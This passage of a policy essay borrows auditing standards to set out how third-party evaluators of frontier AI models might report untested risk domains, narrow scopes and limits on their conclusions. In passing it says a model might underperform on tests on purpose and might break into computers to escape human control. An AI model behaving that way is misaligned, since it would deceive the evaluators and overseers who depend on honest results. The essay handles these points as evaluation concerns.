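| £5 million | 42% | Loss of £50,000 | Qualified or disclaimer |
| £11 million | 92% | Loss of £1.55 million | Disclaimer |

In the first row, the auditor does not need to modify the opinion, because even the loss of the entire inventory would reduce the profit by only 1%. In the second, a quarter of the profit is in doubt, but readers can still learn a great deal from the rest of the accounts. In the last row, too little of the accounts is free from doubt to support an "except for" opinion.

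The third row is a matter of judgement. ISA 705 gives no percentage for a "substantial proportion", so two competent auditors could disagree about whether 42% qualifies. One might favour a disclaimer because a plausible error would turn the profit into a loss. The other might favour a qualified opinion because more than half of the net assets are confirmed, and readers who know the exact size of the gap can allow for it.

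The specimen reports in ISA 705 include two cases on either side of the uncertain boundary between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer. In both, a group's auditor is denied access to a business in which the group has invested. When the business is a foreign associate, the auditor considers the possible effects material but not pervasive, and qualifies the opinion. When it is a joint venture that accounts for over 90% of the group's net assets, the auditor disclaims an opinion. Both auditors lack evidence for much the same reason, so the outcomes differ because of the size of what they couldn't check.

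A disclaimer can also result from several gaps in the evidence together. In another sample report, the auditor was appointed too late to see the inventory counts at the start and end of the year. The company had also introduced a new computer system that produced numerous errors in its record of what customers owed. The auditor could not confirm the inventory or the customer debts by other means, and judged the possible effects to be pervasive.

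These examples also show that auditors don't apply the first part of the definition of "pervasive" literally. An error in inventory also changes the cost of sales, profit, tax and owners' equity, yet in one of ISA 705's specimen reports the auditor treats a misstatement with all these effects as not pervasive. In practice, an error from one identifiable source can count as confined even if it changes other figures through the calculations. Otherwise, almost every material error would be pervasive and auditors could rarely give a qualified opinion.

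When auditors disclaim an opinion because evidence is missing, their report opens with "We were engaged to audit" instead of "We have audited". They state that they do not express an opinion and have not obtained enough evidence for one, and they leave out the usual sentence that the evidence was sufficient. They must still describe any other problem they know of that would have required a modified opinion. Otherwise, a company with a known misstatement might prefer a disclaimer, because the report could then omit the misstatement.

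### The accounts of the United States government

The United States government is the largest real case available. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits on behalf of Congress, has examined the government's consolidated financial statements every year since fiscal year 1997 and has never been able to give an opinion on the main ones. The Treasury prepares the annual financial report from information supplied by 167 federal entities. The New Jersey Society of Certified Public Accountants' *Financial Report of the U.S. Government* (2026) counts 29 consecutive years of disclaimers of opinion through fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. GAO put the government's net costs for that year at about $7.3 trillion.

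GAO's primary reasons are serious financial management problems at the Department of Defense and the government's inability to account adequately for transactions between its own agencies. For example, if one agency records a sale of $500 million in services to another, and the buyer records a purchase of $430 million, the two entries should cancel out in the combined accounts but leave $70 million unexplained. The mistake could be in either agency's books. Because many agencies trade with one another, the auditor can't trace such differences to one part of the government and set that part aside.

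The Departments of Education and Agriculture also contributed to the disclaimer on the government as a whole for fiscal year 2024. According to GAO, Education received a disclaimer on its own statements because of errors in the data behind its estimates of what student loans would cost, and Agriculture received a qualified opinion after it could not support certain obligations for food assistance. GAO's *U.S. Government's 2025 and 2024 Consolidated Financial Statements* again refers to significant entities with disclaimed, qualified or unaudited figures.

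GAO works under American standards rather than ISA 705, but the case fits the international definition of "pervasive" well. The Defense Department makes up a large part of the government's financial statements, and the mismatches between agencies are not confined to any one part of them. An "except for" opinion would have to exclude so much that readers couldn't easily tell what remained.

GAO also disclaims an opinion on the separate "sustainability" statements, which project the government's finances over the long term. The word "disclaimer" alone doesn't show that the cause here is different. It is uncertainty about the future, primarily about whether projected reductions in the growth of Medicare costs will happen. Better bookkeeping could eventually remove the first disclaimer but not the second, because no present record can establish what Medicare will cost decades from now.

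After 29 repetitions, anyone who follows federal finances probably learns little from the disclaimer itself. The reasons for it are more useful because they identify what needs to be fixed. Congress has set a deadline for one of the fixes. GAO reports that the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the department receives an unmodified opinion by 31 December 2028. Meeting that deadline wouldn't guarantee an opinion on the whole government, since the mismatches between agencies might remain.

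### Piecemeal opinions

An auditor who has to disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole may still have excellent evidence about some of them. In the case of the £11 million inventory, for instance, the bank might have confirmed the company's exact cash balance. The auditor might then be tempted to add to the disclaimer that the cash figure is fair.

Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the financial statements as a whole, or gives an adverse opinion on them, may not include in the same report an unmodified opinion on a single statement or on specific items under the same accounting rules. Auditors call such partial approvals piecemeal opinions. According to IAASA, they would contradict the auditor's conclusion on the whole.

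An auditor can say without contradiction that they can't judge the accounts as a whole but that the cash figure is right. The better argument for the ban is that a report that declined to give an opinion but approved cash, buildings and bank loans would look mostly favourable to readers, and a company could quote the approvals in its publicity. IAASA gives a similar reason for the related rule that an auditor who disclaims an opinion normally may not include a "key audit matters" section, where auditors discuss the most significant issues in an audit. Including it might make the accounts seem more credible on those issues than they deserve.

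Another argument is that items in a set of accounts depend on one another. An auditor who approves the figure for what a company owes its suppliers, but cannot verify its inventory, may have overlooked that unrecorded deliveries would raise both figures. This argument is strong for closely linked items and weak for others, such as a bank balance that the bank has confirmed. It is weaker still when no common ledger links the parts, as with an AI model's skills in cyber and biology.

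The ban deprives readers of information the auditor has. A lender who cares only about the company's cash gets no help from the disclaimer, even though the auditor could give an opinion on the cash. But the ban covers only opinions in the same report, so an auditor can accept a separate engagement to report on one element. The U.S. government's accounts show how separate reports can coexist. The Department of Agriculture's auditor gave a qualified opinion on that department's statements while GAO disclaimed an opinion on the government's, and the two reports are easy to tell apart.

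A new amendment extends the same caution to whether the company will survive. Accountants normally prepare accounts on the assumption that a company will stay in business, and auditors assess whether that assumption is appropriate. IAASB has added a statement to its specimen disclaimers in which the auditor reports being unable to conclude whether it is. The change applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern*. Readers of such a disclaimer can't assume that the auditor found nothing wrong just because it raises no doubts about the company's survival.

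ISA 705 allows auditors to split their opinion when the division is clean. Suppose a new auditor missed the inventory count at the start of the year but attended the one at the end. The auditor can confirm the closing inventory and the year-end financial position, but not the opening inventory, which leaves the year's profit in doubt. If the possible effect on profit is pervasive, the auditor may disclaim an opinion on the results and cash flows and still give an unmodified opinion on the year-end position. IAASA doesn't treat this as a contradiction, because the auditor has not disclaimed an opinion on the financial statements as a whole.

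## Engagements that are narrow by agreement or by law

Auditors qualify an opinion for missing evidence to warn readers that they couldn't get something the audit required. Outside evaluators of AI models, by contrast, never agreed to test much of what they leave untested. METR, for example, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against one threshold in one company's rulebook. If a developer and an evaluator agree to test only cyber capabilities and the evaluator completes those tests, an "except for" qualification about biology would wrongly suggest that the work was unfinished.

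Readers can still badly misread a narrow evaluation, as the official did who took a cyber-only statement as clearance in biology, even though everyone involved in that evaluation may have done exactly what they had agreed. *AI assessments*, a policy paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, reports that the scope of such assessments can be narrow or very broad, and lists poorly defined subjects among the obstacles to useful assessments. Other fields have dealt with narrow subjects for much longer, and their rules differ mainly in whether anyone has to justify what they left out.

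### The rational purpose test

Accountants also examine things other than accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. The IAASB's standard for that work is ISAE 3000, which countries adopt in national editions such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). It is the closest of the accounting standards to AI evaluation, because its subject can be almost anything measurable against suitable criteria.

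ISAE 3000 uses the term "attestation engagement" in a way that could confuse readers of AI reports. It means an engagement in which somebody else does the measuring and the practitioner (the person giving assurance) checks the result. An AI evaluator who runs their own tests and signs the findings is performing what accountants call a "direct engagement". The IAASB wrote the standard for attestation engagements, but practitioners may adapt it for direct ones.

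Practitioners can't accept any job a client offers. They must first establish that the subject is appropriate, that the criteria are suitable, that they can expect to get the evidence, and that the engagement has a "rational purpose". To judge the purpose, they consider questions such as these:

- Who will use the report, and is it likely to spread beyond those users?
- Does the client expect to exclude parts of the subject, and why?
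- Who chose the criteria, and how much room for bias do they leave?
- Are there significant limits on the practitioner's work?
- Does the client want to attach the practitioner's name to the subject in an inappropriate way?

The hypothetical cyber attestation would do poorly on the first two because its single sentence was bound to reach people who didn't know about the forty exercises, and nobody had recorded why biology was left out.

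ISAE 3000 gives the example of a company that runs several programmes that affect the environment and asks for a report on only those with good outcomes. The standard advises the practitioner to consider whether the company has more significant programmes with worse outcomes that it isn't reporting. When a developer requests a cyber attestation, the equivalent for an AI evaluator would be to ask for the results of the developer's own biology tests.

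A practitioner may also report on just one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the whole subject. An evaluator with sound tests for cyber capabilities but none for loss of control could use this rule to justify a cyber-only attestation.

A stricter rule applies when the client restricts the work in advance. If the practitioner believes the restriction would force them to disclaim a conclusion, they must turn the engagement down unless the law requires them to accept it. Suppose a developer wants a conclusion on all four risks in the EU Code but offers only five days of access. An evaluator following ISAE 3000 would probably have to refuse. If the developer asks for a conclusion on cyber risk alone, five days may be enough. The rule would then no longer apply, and the narrower engagement would only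 have to pass the rational purpose test.

### Auditing one figure

Financial auditors can also audit a single item, such as the total that customers owe a company. The rules are in ISA 805. The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, publishes the British version, *ISA (UK) 805 (Updated September 2025)* (2025).

An auditor with a narrow subject must still understand the company and comply with every relevant auditing standard, including the one on fraud. An auditor who doesn't also audit the full accounts must decide whether the narrow audit is practicable, since they will know less about the company and the quality of its records. The auditor may also have to examine related items.

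An AI evaluator with a narrow scope may still need information from outside it. Someone who tests only cyber skills needs to know whether the model might be failing on purpose, which is a question about the whole model. An evaluator of loss of control would also want the cyber results, because an AI system trying to escape human control might need to break into computers.

An auditor who reports on both the full accounts and one item must give separate opinions and keep them clearly distinct. The rules tighten if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion on the full accounts or found them unfair. The auditor may then approve a single item only if all of these hold:

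1. No law or regulation forbids it.
2. The auditor's two reports are not published together.
3. The item is not a major portion of the accounts.

A whole balance sheet always counts as a major portion of the accounts, so an auditor who has disclaimed an opinion on the full accounts can't approve the balance sheet, even in a separate document.

An AI evaluator could easily meet the second condition by publishing its cyber attestation separately from the report that disclaims a conclusion on the whole model. The third is much harder to apply because nobody has a way to measure how much of a model's total danger comes from its cyber capabilities, whereas an auditor can compare customer debts with total assets in the same currency.

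### Findings without a conclusion

In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings without giving a conclusion. IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018), an early version of the current standard, rules out gathering evidence for "an opinion or conclusion in any form".

For example, a foundation might want to know how a charity spent a grant. The practitioner compares fifty invoices with the charity's bank payments and reports that forty-eight match. The foundation then decides whether the two mismatches are a problem and whether fifty invoices were enough. Regulators, funding bodies and creditors use such reports, according to IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400 (Revised)*.

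According to the AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, the practitioner can't draw a conclusion because they didn't choose the checks by assessing what was material or where errors were likely, so they can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient. Practitioners should therefore accept the work only if the report's users don't need assurance.

The engineer's reading of the cyber attestation, that the model failed forty text exercises with this set-up, is a report of this kind. Such reports don't solve the scope problem in general, because an official who has to decide whether a model is safe to release needs assurance. Given only the forty failures, the official would have to judge what they imply about safety without the evaluator's knowledge.

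Secrecy is another obstacle. The foundation can judge the check of fifty invoices because the report describes it. If an AI evaluator keeps the exercises private, the public can't judge whether they were the right ones. Reports of this kind would suit a regulator with specialists who could see the exercises in confidence and draw their own conclusions.

### Carve-outs and security certificates

For a SOC 2 report, which is common in the American software industry, an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as the security of its customers' data. When a payroll provider runs its software on another firm's cloud servers, many of the controls belong to the cloud firm.

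The payroll provider can choose the "inclusive" method, in which the accountant also examines the cloud firm's relevant controls, or the "carve-out" method, in which the accountant leaves them out. A carve-out report must identify the service the cloud firm provides and the kinds of controls the payroll provider assumes the firm has. Readers can then see that their data is safe only if those assumptions hold, and they can ask the cloud firm for its own report.

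A carve-out differs from an ordinary exclusion because the conclusion depends on the part left out. For example, a conclusion about a model's cyber capabilities may well depend on whether customers can fine-tune the model, but it doesn't depend on the model's untested biology skills. An evaluator could write, "We assumed that the hosting company prevents customers from fine-tuning the model, and we did not test this."

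A company seeking certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, must write a Statement of Applicability. In it, the company must list the controls it needs, give its reasons for including them, state whether it has put them in place, and justify leaving out any of the 93 controls in the annex to the 2022 edition. For example, a company that writes no software might exclude secure coding.

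Like a reference list, the annex exposes omissions because the company being certified didn't write it, and the certifier can challenge a weak reason for leaving something out. An AI evaluator could likewise explain why it left out any of the EU Code's four risks. But companies often show outsiders the certificate without the Statement, so a customer may never see the exclusions. An AI evaluator should put its reasons in the public part of the attestation.

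Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product against a set of security claims, and a national body publishes a certification report. These reports normally include a "clarification of scope", which may cover functions the laboratory didn't test, threats the product doesn't counter, and conditions the customer has to meet. For instance, a firewall's certificate might be valid only if outsiders can't physically reach the machine.

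This is the only one of these devices aimed squarely at misreading. A reference list shows which domains are blank, but it doesn't correct someone who assumes that "cyber: tested" includes attacks on power stations. An AI evaluator could ask a few outsiders what they think the attestation covers and then answer their mistakes directly:

> Readers may take this result to cover industrial control systems. It does not. Our exercises involved office networks only.

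### When a law sets the scope

Legislators can also make an assessment narrow. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used to choose job applicants, independent auditors calculate selection or scoring rates for groups defined by characteristics such as race, ethnicity or sex. The software could have nearly equal rates for every group and still pick people who would do the job badly, since its accuracy isn't part of the calculation.

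The closest law for frontier AI is Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, while California and New York don't. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

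Another law firm's summary, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the subject of the audit as compliance with the Act's obligations. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is narrower. The auditor examines compliance with Section 10, under which a large developer must do the following:

- publish a framework for catastrophic risk, including how it sets and checks capability thresholds, and follow it;
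- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and their results;
- send the state regular summaries of risks from its own internal use of its models;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so it falls outside the audit unless the company's own framework repeats it.

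The Illinois audit does not require the auditor to test a model. If a company's framework promises biology tests before each release, the auditor checks whether the company ran them, not whether the tests were any good or what the model can do. ACCA and EY distinguish between assessments of governance, conformity with rules, and performance. The Illinois audit combines the first two, so a company that followed its own procedures could pass even if its model were dangerous.

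The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk narrows the subject again. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain conduct by the model without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from control. Cyberattacks fall in the unsupervised conduct category, so a model that helps a hacker who directs every step doesn't clearly qualify. The EU Code's cyber risk category would cover large attacks of that kind. The Illinois definition has no separate category for harmful manipulation.

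#### Must the Illinois auditor report exclusions?

The Act lists seven things the audit report must include, and a list of exclusions isn't one of them. The closest item is "the methodology of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed". A careful reader might infer some gaps from that description, but only if they already know what the audit should have covered.

The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and may black out trade secrets and certain other sensitive material. It must then describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Nobody would have to explain why the auditor never covered a subject such as biology.

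Professional standards may also require auditors to disclose some gaps. The Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If this includes rules like those in ISAE 3000, an auditor would have to consider modifying the conclusion when the company refused to provide a necessary document. But the Act doesn't name any standards, so an auditor and a company could disagree about which ones apply. Even read as broadly as possible, those rules concern evidence about Section 10 and don't require anyone to mention that the model itself wasn't tested.

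An auditor who wanted to be clear could simply add the point, since the seven items are a minimum:

> We audited the company's compliance with Section 10 of the Act. We did not test any model's capabilities, and we reach no conclusion about whether any model is dangerous.

The law does help capability evaluators a little, by requiring the developer's report on a new model to state which languages the model supports and which forms of output it can produce. An evaluator who tested only English text can mark the other listed languages and outputs "not tested". The developer writes the list, but would find it harder to shorten than a list of dangers, because customers need to know what a product can do. The list does not cover forms of input, so the evaluator would still have to ask about images and speech.

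The EU Code's commitments bind the developers that sign it, not the independent evaluators they bring in, so an evaluator who left out a domain without explanation would not break any commitment of their own. A developer's contract with the evaluator could require an explanation.

ISAE 3000 is also weaker where legislators set the scope. Public sector practitioners may generally assume that an engagement created by law has a rational purpose. If the law prescribes the report's wording, they must still consider whether readers might misunderstand it and whether an explanation would help. But the legislature mostly decides what to leave out, and it can't revisit that decision each time a new model appears.

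### Which devices could AI evaluators use now?

| Device | Who sets the scope | Must anyone justify exclusions? | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | Client and practitioner | The practitioner considers the reasons before accepting | Assurance on the part examined |
| ISA 805 | Client and auditor | No, but the narrow audit must be practicable | Opinion on the single item |
| ISRS 4400 | Client and practitioner | No | Findings only |
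| SOC 2 carve-out | The company under examination | No, but the report must disclose them | Opinion that leaves out the subcontractor's controls |
| Statement of Applicability | The company, checked by a certifier | Yes, for every control in the annex | Certificate for the management system |
| Common Criteria clarification | Whoever writes the security claims, usually the vendor | Usually disclosure only | Certificate that the product meets those claims |
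| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature | No, only redactions | Whether the developer substantially complied |

Evaluators could adopt the Statement of Applicability and the clarification of scope now. Each takes a page or less and requires no change in the law. Both work even when the tests are secret, because the evaluator names domains and likely misunderstandings rather than the test exercises. Evaluators could just as easily borrow carve-out wording for anything the conclusion depends on.

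Full assurance under ISAE 3000 is further off. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that the field should stop reinventing the standard and supply what it lacks, mainly suitable criteria. He points to audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, for which the Commission used ISAE 3000 as its benchmark. By his account, auditors handled questions about procedures well but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because criteria for that were largely absent and each firm had to build its own.

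Brown has an interest in the matter because he runs an AI audit firm that lobbied for the Commission's choice. His account of the bottleneck is still persuasive, and it applies fairly strongly to dangerous capabilities, where developers write most of the thresholds and often don't specify which results would cross them. An accounting firm would probably also need outside specialists to run the tests. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules, including those in ISAE 3000, on using such experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

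Early trials suggest that the reporting format can be adapted, at least for ordinary systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance process with a report template that draws on business accounting. Trials in two organisations, on a tool for tagging documents and another for allocating housing assistance, found early signs that the process was usable, though neither case involved a dangerous capability.

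In the meantime, an evaluator can ask the rational purpose questions without claiming to follow ISAE 3000. Practitioners may make that claim only if they meet all of the standard's relevant requirements, including its rules on ethics and on quality control within the firm.

### Choosing a flattering question

All of these devices allow a developer to commission a report on the domain where its model looks best. Even with honest work by the evaluator and an accurate scope statement, the developer could still advertise the model as independently tested.

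A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous in exactly one of four domains and an 80% chance that it is dangerous in none. An evaluator tests one domain perfectly and finds nothing. If the evaluator picked the domain at random, the chance that the model is dangerous somewhere falls to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

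If the developer had privately tested all four and offered a safe one, the evaluator was certain to find nothing, and the chance stays at 20%. But suppose the evaluator chose the most worrying domain, and the reader agrees that any danger has a 70% chance of being there. The chance then falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

A clean result in a domain the developer picked may provide almost no evidence about the whole model, while the same amount of work in a well-chosen domain can be quite informative.

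Experience with corporate sustainability reports suggests that an acceptance test won't solve this by itself. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement*, first published in 2019, found that managers set the scope and many reports were one-sided. This practice had not changed even though the rational purpose test had been in force since December 2015. Practitioners feared that if they pushed for a broader scope, clients would move to less scrupulous competitors. They also had to apply the test before the engagement began, when they could spend little time on it.

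The article treats the test as a ban on accepting work when the practitioner suspects that the client has excluded relevant information. ISAE 3000 only lists exclusions and their reasons as things that practitioners may need to consider. This softer wording may partly explain why so little changed. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, responded with its own guidance, *SAAEPS 1* (2018), to help practitioners judge whether a sustainability engagement has a rational purpose.

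Banning narrow engagements outright would go too far. A paper for AUASB records feedback that draft guidance made a potentially dangerous generalisation by treating any partial scope as raising the risk that an engagement has no rational purpose. This criticism is fair, because a firm that knows only cyber should test only cyber, and several good narrow attestations by different specialists would be better than one firm's shallow survey of everything.

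Evaluators can accept a narrow scope and still guard against one chosen to flatter the developer. They can ask to see the developer's own results in the excluded domains and report any refusal. They can record who chose the domain and what that party already knew about it. If the scope changes after testing has begun, they can follow ISAE 3000, which bars practitioners from agreeing to a change without reasonable justification and from disregarding evidence they already have. Under that rule, an evaluator who saw alarming biology scores in the first week couldn't agree to a cyber-only report and ignore those scores.

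These steps still depend on the evaluator's willingness to displease a client. A public scope table depends on it less, because readers can see that three of the four rows are blank even if the evaluator didn't complain. The law may also discourage developers from overselling a narrow result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that cited a cyber attestation as proof that its model posed no catastrophic risk would have trouble with that defence if the attestation listed biology as not tested.

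## How untested areas should qualify the overall conclusion

A developer that advertises a cyber attestation as proof of general safety may break the law in Illinois, and it also reasons badly. It has moved from "nothing dangerous in the domain we tested" to "nothing dangerous". The argument against that move has four steps:

1. The overall conclusion "the model reaches no critical threshold" covers every domain that has a critical threshold.
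2. It is true only if it is true in each of those domains.
3. In a domain that nobody has tested, the evaluator has only a prior belief, meaning whatever confidence they can draw from the model's age, its size and its results elsewhere.
4. The evaluator therefore can't be more confident in the overall conclusion than in their prior belief about any one untested domain.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator works from a reference list of five domains. After testing cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control, the evaluator is 95% confident for each that the model is below the threshold. Nobody has tested biology or chemistry, and the evaluator's prior confidence for each is 70%.

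The chance that the model is below all five thresholds can't exceed the lowest of these figures, 70%. It gets that high only if the dangers coincide, so that a model with any dangerous capability always has dangerous capabilities in both biology and chemistry. At the other extreme, the dangers never coincide and their chances add up:

1 − (3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.25

If the five domains are independent, the evaluator can multiply:

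0.95³ × 0.70² ≈ 0.42

Under that last assumption, an evaluator who signs "no critical threshold" attests to a claim that is more likely false than true, even though every test went well.

The next table shows what further work would achieve, assuming that all the new results are reassuring.

| Further work | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 42% | 70% |
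| More tests in the three tested domains, raising each to 99% | 37% | 48% | 70% |
| Biology tests, raising biology to 95% | 50% | 57% | 70% |
| Biology and chemistry tests, raising both to 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |

Untested domains limit how strong a claim about the whole model can be, and more cyber tests can't raise that limit, however good they are. An evaluator who wants to support such a claim should usually spend the next month on an untested domain.

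The 70% is the weakest number here, because it is a matter of opinion. One expert might put it at 50% and another at 90%, and the test results can't show which is right. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to report each domain separately, so that readers can supply their own figure for the untested ones.

### Findings of danger survive the gaps

Untested areas weaken only claims that a capability is absent. The claim "The model reaches at least one critical threshold" is true if the model reaches the threshold in a single domain. An evaluator who is 97% confident that a model crosses the cyber threshold can therefore be at least 97% confident in that claim, even if they tested no other domain. Testing biology as well could raise that confidence but not lower it.

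A narrow evaluation is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A firm that tests only cyber capabilities can establish that a model is dangerous, but it can't rule out dangers in the areas it didn't test.

Evaluators who find a danger still need a scope statement, because readers may take "the model crosses the cyber threshold" to mean that it crosses no threshold in any other domain, even those that weren't tested. A developer that strengthened its cyber safeguards and left its biology safeguards unchanged would be relying on that inference.

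### Can tested domains inform untested ones?

One could object that the 70% is too pessimistic. AI models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a model that fails every cyber exercise is probably weak in biology too.

There is good evidence that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. When Zhu hid each of the four benchmarks of professional work in turn and predicted it from the rest, a plain average of the other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and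 ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

A correlation this strong is useful when a model is far below a threshold but much less useful when it is close. Zhu's average missed the hidden score by about 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the models' scores are spread). If cyber scores predicted biology scores equally well and the errors followed a bell curve, a model predicted to be 1.5 standard deviations below the biology threshold would have less than a 0.1% chance of being above it. A model predicted to be half a standard deviation below would have about a 15% chance.

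Nobody has shown that the prediction would be that good. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, instruction following and professional work, but not weapons or escape from human control. Part of the correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range includes no fall at all. If the fall is real, a cyber score is a weaker guide to how a model compares in biology with others released the same month.

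Scores can also correlate without measuring the same skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with one another. For instance, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.50 with a law school admission test. So a good result on one safety test may be a poor predictor of results on another.

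The most worrying evidence comes from predictions *within* a domain, which should be easier than predictions between domains. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at AISI, examined whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts its performance on hard ones. An AI judge compared transcripts of correctly solved tasks from newer models with those from models of the previous half-year. Across science, maths, coding and cyber, predictions based on these comparisons had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the old models' average.

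The method failed badly in early 2025 with the arrival of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In maths, the judge underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's capability scale. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. A relationship learned from older models can therefore fail when a new kind arrives, which is when governments most need to know what a model can do.

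Auditors don't treat a blocked test as a scope limitation if other evidence is good enough. A cyber result could stand in for a biology test in the same way, if four conditions held:

- Evaluators had tested many earlier models in both domains and measured how well one result predicts the other.
- The prediction had worked on models that played no part in deriving it, including models of the same kind as this one.
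- The predicted score was further below the threshold than the known error could plausibly reach.
- The developer had not given the model special training or tools in biology.

None of these studies meets the first condition for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For now, correlation can change a reader's prior belief but can't replace the test. If reassuring cyber results raised the evaluator's figure for biology and chemistry from 70% to 85%, the ceiling on the overall conclusion would also rise to 85%, but the four-step argument would otherwise still hold. The objector should also accept that, if skills are correlated, a model found to be dangerous in cyber is more likely to be dangerous in biology.

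### Something is always untested

Evaluators can't test everything, but they don't have to disclaim every conclusion. How much an omission weakens a conclusion depends on how plausible the untested threat is. If everyone is 99.9% sure that a model can't do some far-fetched thing, leaving it untested still allows up to 99.9% confidence in the overall conclusion.

Unlikely threats can still add up. If there are a hundred and each is 99.9% likely to be absent, the chance that all are absent could be as low as 90%.

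Making a smaller claim offers better protection. An evaluator can finish testing whether a model is "below the critical threshold in each of the five domains on this list", at least against the threat models they chose, because the claim has a definite number of parts. "Not dangerous" has no such limit, so no evaluator should sign it. The objector is right about unlimited claims like this, but the objection does not rule out attestation in general.

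### Candour and competition

Evaluators that disclose what they didn't test may lose business. If two firms test the same three domains and only one mentions that it skipped biology and chemistry, the other firm's report looks better. Developers that choose their own evaluators may prefer that firm.

This is a problem when each evaluator decides what to list. It mostly disappears if everyone uses the same reference list and readers treat an unmarked row as untested. The silent firm would then gain nothing, since its two blanks would count the same as the candid firm's two admissions, and the candid firm would at least get credit for explaining them. Similarly, IAASA wants auditors to word modified opinions consistently because consistency helps users understand the report and notice unusual circumstances.

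Common wording won't stop a developer from shopping around for an auditor before anyone writes a report. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement so that companies can't pick whichever auditor offers the most favourable ones. Until something like this exists, candour will probably put careful evaluators at some disadvantage. Insurers and governments could reduce that disadvantage by refusing attestations that lack a complete table.

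### True findings about the wrong thing

Even a complete table describes only one model in one set-up, while readers often want to know about a company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part, or a simplified version, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four kinds, and in each the auditor's finding about the part can still be true.

The first is *portfolio blindness*. A developer has many models, including staff-only research versions, previews for partners and variants made for particular customers. An evaluator may correctly report that the public flagship is below every threshold while a more capable model is running inside the company. As with domains, nobody can be more confident that all of a company's models are below a threshold than they are about the model they are least sure of.

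*Configuration drift* happens when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. A developer might add a tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. If an evaluator tested without web access, the result no longer describes the product once the developer turns web access on. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audits of models as the most direct source of evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also as the kind that goes out of date fastest.

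A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional* safety. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still supply the pieces across several chats, or help when software has it carry out a long chain of steps. An evaluator who tested each step separately could report every result accurately and still miss the danger.

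The last is a *boundary mismatch* in security. A company may guard its public service well but its stored model weights badly. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Weak security for the weights has little bearing on an attestation of what a model can do with its safeguards off, but it can make an attestation about safeguards nearly worthless.

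Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. That is sensible for the audits they propose, which would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models, but a firm hired to test one model can't judge the whole company. It can name the exact version and configuration it tested and say that its conclusion does not cover other models, later configurations or theft of the weights.

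### Four possible responses

An evaluator who has gaps to report can respond in three ways, and someone who has to act on the report has a fourth.

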